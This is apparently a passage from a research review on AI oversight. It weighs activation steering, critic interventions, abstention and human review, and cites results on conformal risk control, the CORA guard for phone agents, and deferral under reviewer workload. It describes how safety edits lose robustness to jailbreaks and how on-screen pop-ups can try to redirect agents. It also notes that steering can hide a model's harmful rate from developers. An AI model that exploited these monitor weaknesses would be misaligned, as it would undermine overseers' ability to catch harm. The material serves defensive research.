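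In practice the overseer has to estimate these reductions. Joshi and colleagues choose the cut-off from n calibration cases and show that the expected risk exceeds the budget by at most an amount on the order of log(n)/n. The bound requires, among other conditions, that inputs with higher predicted benefits actually benefit on average, by an amount that doesn't shrink too fast as the prediction approaches zero. A need detector wouldn't automatically meet this condition, because it doesn't predict benefit.

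If the fallback never fails, the guarantee becomes exact and requires only exchangeability. No activation edit is that reliable, but other fallbacks can be, depending on what the loss counts as failure. A fixed refusal never fails if the loss counts harmful outputs, and leaving the activations alone never fails if it counts right answers that the edit breaks. Prinster and colleagues similarly keep their safe starting policy when no more aggressive setting stays within the risk limit.

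### When accurate warnings make things worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a system acts on good forecasts of failure. Their critic, a small language model, predicts during a task whether an agent will fail. If the predicted chance of failure exceeds 60%, the system either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning to its context. Neither is an activation edit, but the gains and losses are counted the same way.

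The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. Even so, on questions that require several steps of research, its interventions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower, and none of the versions tested improved the other two models. On simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B usually fails, the best version raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

If a failure and a disrupted success cost the same, intervening on every input helps when

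failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

The recovery rate is the share of failures that the intervention fixes, and the disruption rate is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these two rates and the agent's failure rate in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In their household pilot, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, so the intervention should help only if the agent fails on more than 82% of tasks without it. The agent failed on 89%, so the rule correctly predicted a gain.

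This is sensible advice, but when all three rates come from the same pilot, the formula only checks whether there were more recoveries than disruptions. It becomes useful for applying the measured recovery and disruption rates to tasks with a different failure rate, which is risky because those rates may change too. The disruption rate is also uncertain, since an agent that fails on 89% of 50 tasks succeeds on only five or six. Some of the apparent disruption is probably chance variation between runs.

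### Edits that weaken related safeguards

The cost of spoiling a good output is easy to underestimate, because an edit can pass every ordinary test and still damage something nobody tested. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, call an edit specific if it changes only the intended behaviour, and they separate three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
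- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours survive, such as refusing harmful requests when the edit is meant to reduce refusals of harmless ones.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. One set of edits aimed to stop the models refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The table shows results for the difference-of-means vector, trained on examples that included correct refusals. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score from a classifier, so higher is better:

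| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The first two columns look like a success with modest side effects. The last column shows a large loss of safety in every model, and the other four steering methods also lowered safety.

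The same thing happened with edits that make a model rely on the text it receives rather than its own memory. After editing, Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer from an updated text 52% of the time, up from 35%, and its accuracy without any text hardly changed. But when the text covered a related topic but didn't contain the answer, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%.

Goyal and Daumé found that activations for jailbreak prompts lie close to those for harmless requests. This suggests a gate that opens for requests that look harmless would probably also open for many jailbreaks, and a success predictor trained on ordinary requests would forecast success for them.

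Rare inputs like these can reverse the decision in the cost example. If 1% of inputs are jailbreaks, the edit turns a safe response into a harmful one on 28% of them, and each such response costs 100, the average cost of an edit rises by 0.28. At a 5% chance of a bad output, editing then costs 0.67, more than the 0.50 for leaving the output alone. The overseer can only discover this added harm by testing the edit on jailbreaks, and new attacks may behave differently from those tested.

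### CORA

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, provide a working example of a system that declines and passes cases on. It oversees agents that operate a phone, where a mistaken tap can send money or share private photos. CORA doesn't edit activations. It decides whether each action the agent proposes should go ahead:

1. The system fixes the user's goal at the start and treats any text on the screen as untrusted, so that a pop-up can't change the goal.
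2. The agent proposes an action, such as tapping a button.
3. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of that particular action, given the goal and the current screen.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the expected share of steps with a harmful executed action is within a chosen budget.
5. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

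Scoring the action as well as the screen matters because "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" can appear side by side.

With a harm budget of 5%, the conformal rule chose a threshold of 0.952 on 1,075 held-out steps. About 90% of actions went ahead, and the harm rate was 2.42%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, 85.8% went ahead and the harm rate was 0.56%. The higher threshold let through about another 4% of all actions, and over 40% of these extra actions were harmful. Under almost any plausible weighting of harm against unnecessary interruptions, an action with a 40% chance of harm should go to the user. The conformal rule lets it through because it limits only total harm and picks the highest threshold that fits the budget. An overseer who can estimate how bad a harmful action is compared with an unnecessary interruption should use that estimate to choose a stricter threshold within the budget.

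Passing a case on also has risks. In a test that included the Diagnostician, 93.3% of actions went ahead at the same threshold and the harm rate was 5.67%, which is over the budget. Presumably the Diagnostician let some of the rejected actions through. The guarantee covers the Guardian's decision to execute an action, so it doesn't limit harm from what happens after a rejection.

On 150 new tasks designed to elicit harm, 4.37% of steps were both harmful and executed when the agent used CORA, compared with 3.58% for the same base agent without it. Feng and colleagues emphasise that the "goal achievement rate" rose from 44% to 80%, but they define this as the share of steps executed, so it doesn't show that more tasks succeeded. On 20 ordinary tasks, the agent completed eight with CORA and six without, but 20 tasks are too few to tell whether CORA made a difference.

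### Unfamiliar inputs and long tasks

On a public benchmark of phone tasks, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. Its guarantee assumes that new steps are exchangeable with the calibration steps. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration steps from commonly used apps, but acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily restore the exact guarantee. Reweighting can't help with an app that has no calibration data.

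An overseer has little reason to trust a forecast that an edit will work on an unfamiliar input. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which concerns choosing treatments for individuals, recommends deferring to an expert or a trusted baseline when the evidence is weak. Unfamiliar inputs can be hard to recognise, because a jailbreak can have ordinary-looking activations even when it differs from familiar inputs in ways that affect whether the edit works.

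Small risks also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of harm, 18% of tasks will include at least one harmful step. To keep this share below 5% whether or not the steps are independent, the risk allowed per step would have to be 0.25%. Conformal risk control needs at least 399 calibration steps to meet that limit, even if none of them leads to harm. A more direct approach is to calibrate on whole tasks and count a loss if any step is harmful.

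One intervention can also lead to others. In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps. Undoing a single action often made the agent abandon a correct answer and try another strategy, which triggered more interventions. When interventions were allowed only after the fifth step, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 53% of the time, about the same as with the critic at its best threshold (54%), but both rates were below the 57% it reached without any intervention. McKenzie and colleagues found that a model sometimes returns to the topic by itself, which is another reason not to edit activations at the first sign of trouble. However, an overseer shouldn't wait if the next step could send a payment.

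### Limited reviewer time

The loss from a review is 1 when the queue is empty, but higher when other cases are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, prove that the best policy passes a case on when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from the review plus the loss from delaying later cases. If a backlog raises the total loss from a review from 1 to 3 in the earlier example, the point at which review becomes better than editing moves from 21% to 74%. A mediocre edit can therefore be worth using when there is a backlog, even if review would be better with an empty queue.

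They also describe a problem for systems that learn while in use. Such a system can learn whether the model was right only from the cases it sends for review. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some group of cases, it stops sending them for review and gets no data to correct the estimate. Their method therefore uses a lower confidence bound for the model's accuracy, so groups with little evidence go to review more often. An overseer that edits outputs has the same problem and could send a random sample of edited outputs to reviewers.

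Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, studied which answers to review first. They took 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. They compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by a combination of risk, severity and ease of repair. Nearly all the answers selected by each method were wrong, but the combined ranking picked about 102 errors that could be repaired with the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone. The benchmark gives no credit for blocking an answer that nobody can repair, so the advantage would probably be smaller where reviewers can block such answers. The combined ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed.

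Reviewers make mistakes too. If they miss 20% of bad outputs in the earlier example, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 2q, where q is the chance of a bad output. At q = 0.3 this is 1.6, so editing is the better choice, with an expected loss of 1.34. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) predicts each reviewer's errors and assigns cases within workload limits. In fraud detection with simulated analysts, this reduced the losses from errors by 8.4% on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a person in the loop may see too little, arrive too late or have no authority to stop the work. Passing a case to such a person is little better than leaving it alone.

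### The case for and against abstaining

The main argument against abstaining is that the model may be about to do harm, and an overseer that leaves the activations alone does nothing to prevent it. An overseer that acts only on strong evidence will let many bad outputs through while it collects that evidence. This argument should count most when a bad output would be severe or irreversible, no reviewer can respond in time, and the edit has seldom made things worse in tests on similar inputs. In that case even a weak edit is better than nothing, and a refusal may be better still if being unhelpful would do little harm.

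An edit based on a weak forecast can turn a good output into a bad one, and the overseer is then responsible for it. For this reason, the overseer should usually leave the input alone when the model is mostly right, since most of the outputs an edit could change are already good. The same applies when nobody has measured how often the edit does damage, or when the likely damage is to a safeguard that ordinary tests don't cover. MERA follows a cautious policy of this kind by making no edits on tasks where no threshold passes its test. If the stakes are high and the forecast is weak, the overseer should pass the input on whenever the delay is acceptable.

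Editing can also hide the original fault. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a group of prompts, and editing it with a steering vector prevents 60% of those answers. Developers who see only the edited outputs observe a rate of 2% and may decide that the model doesn't need retraining. If a later update to the model makes the steering vector useless, the rate returns to 5% even though the model has no new fault. An overseer can reduce this risk by also running the unedited model on a sample of the inputs where it applies the edit, and recording both outputs. These records would also show how often the edit fixes or spoils an output, and both rates are needed to calculate whether editing is worthwhile.
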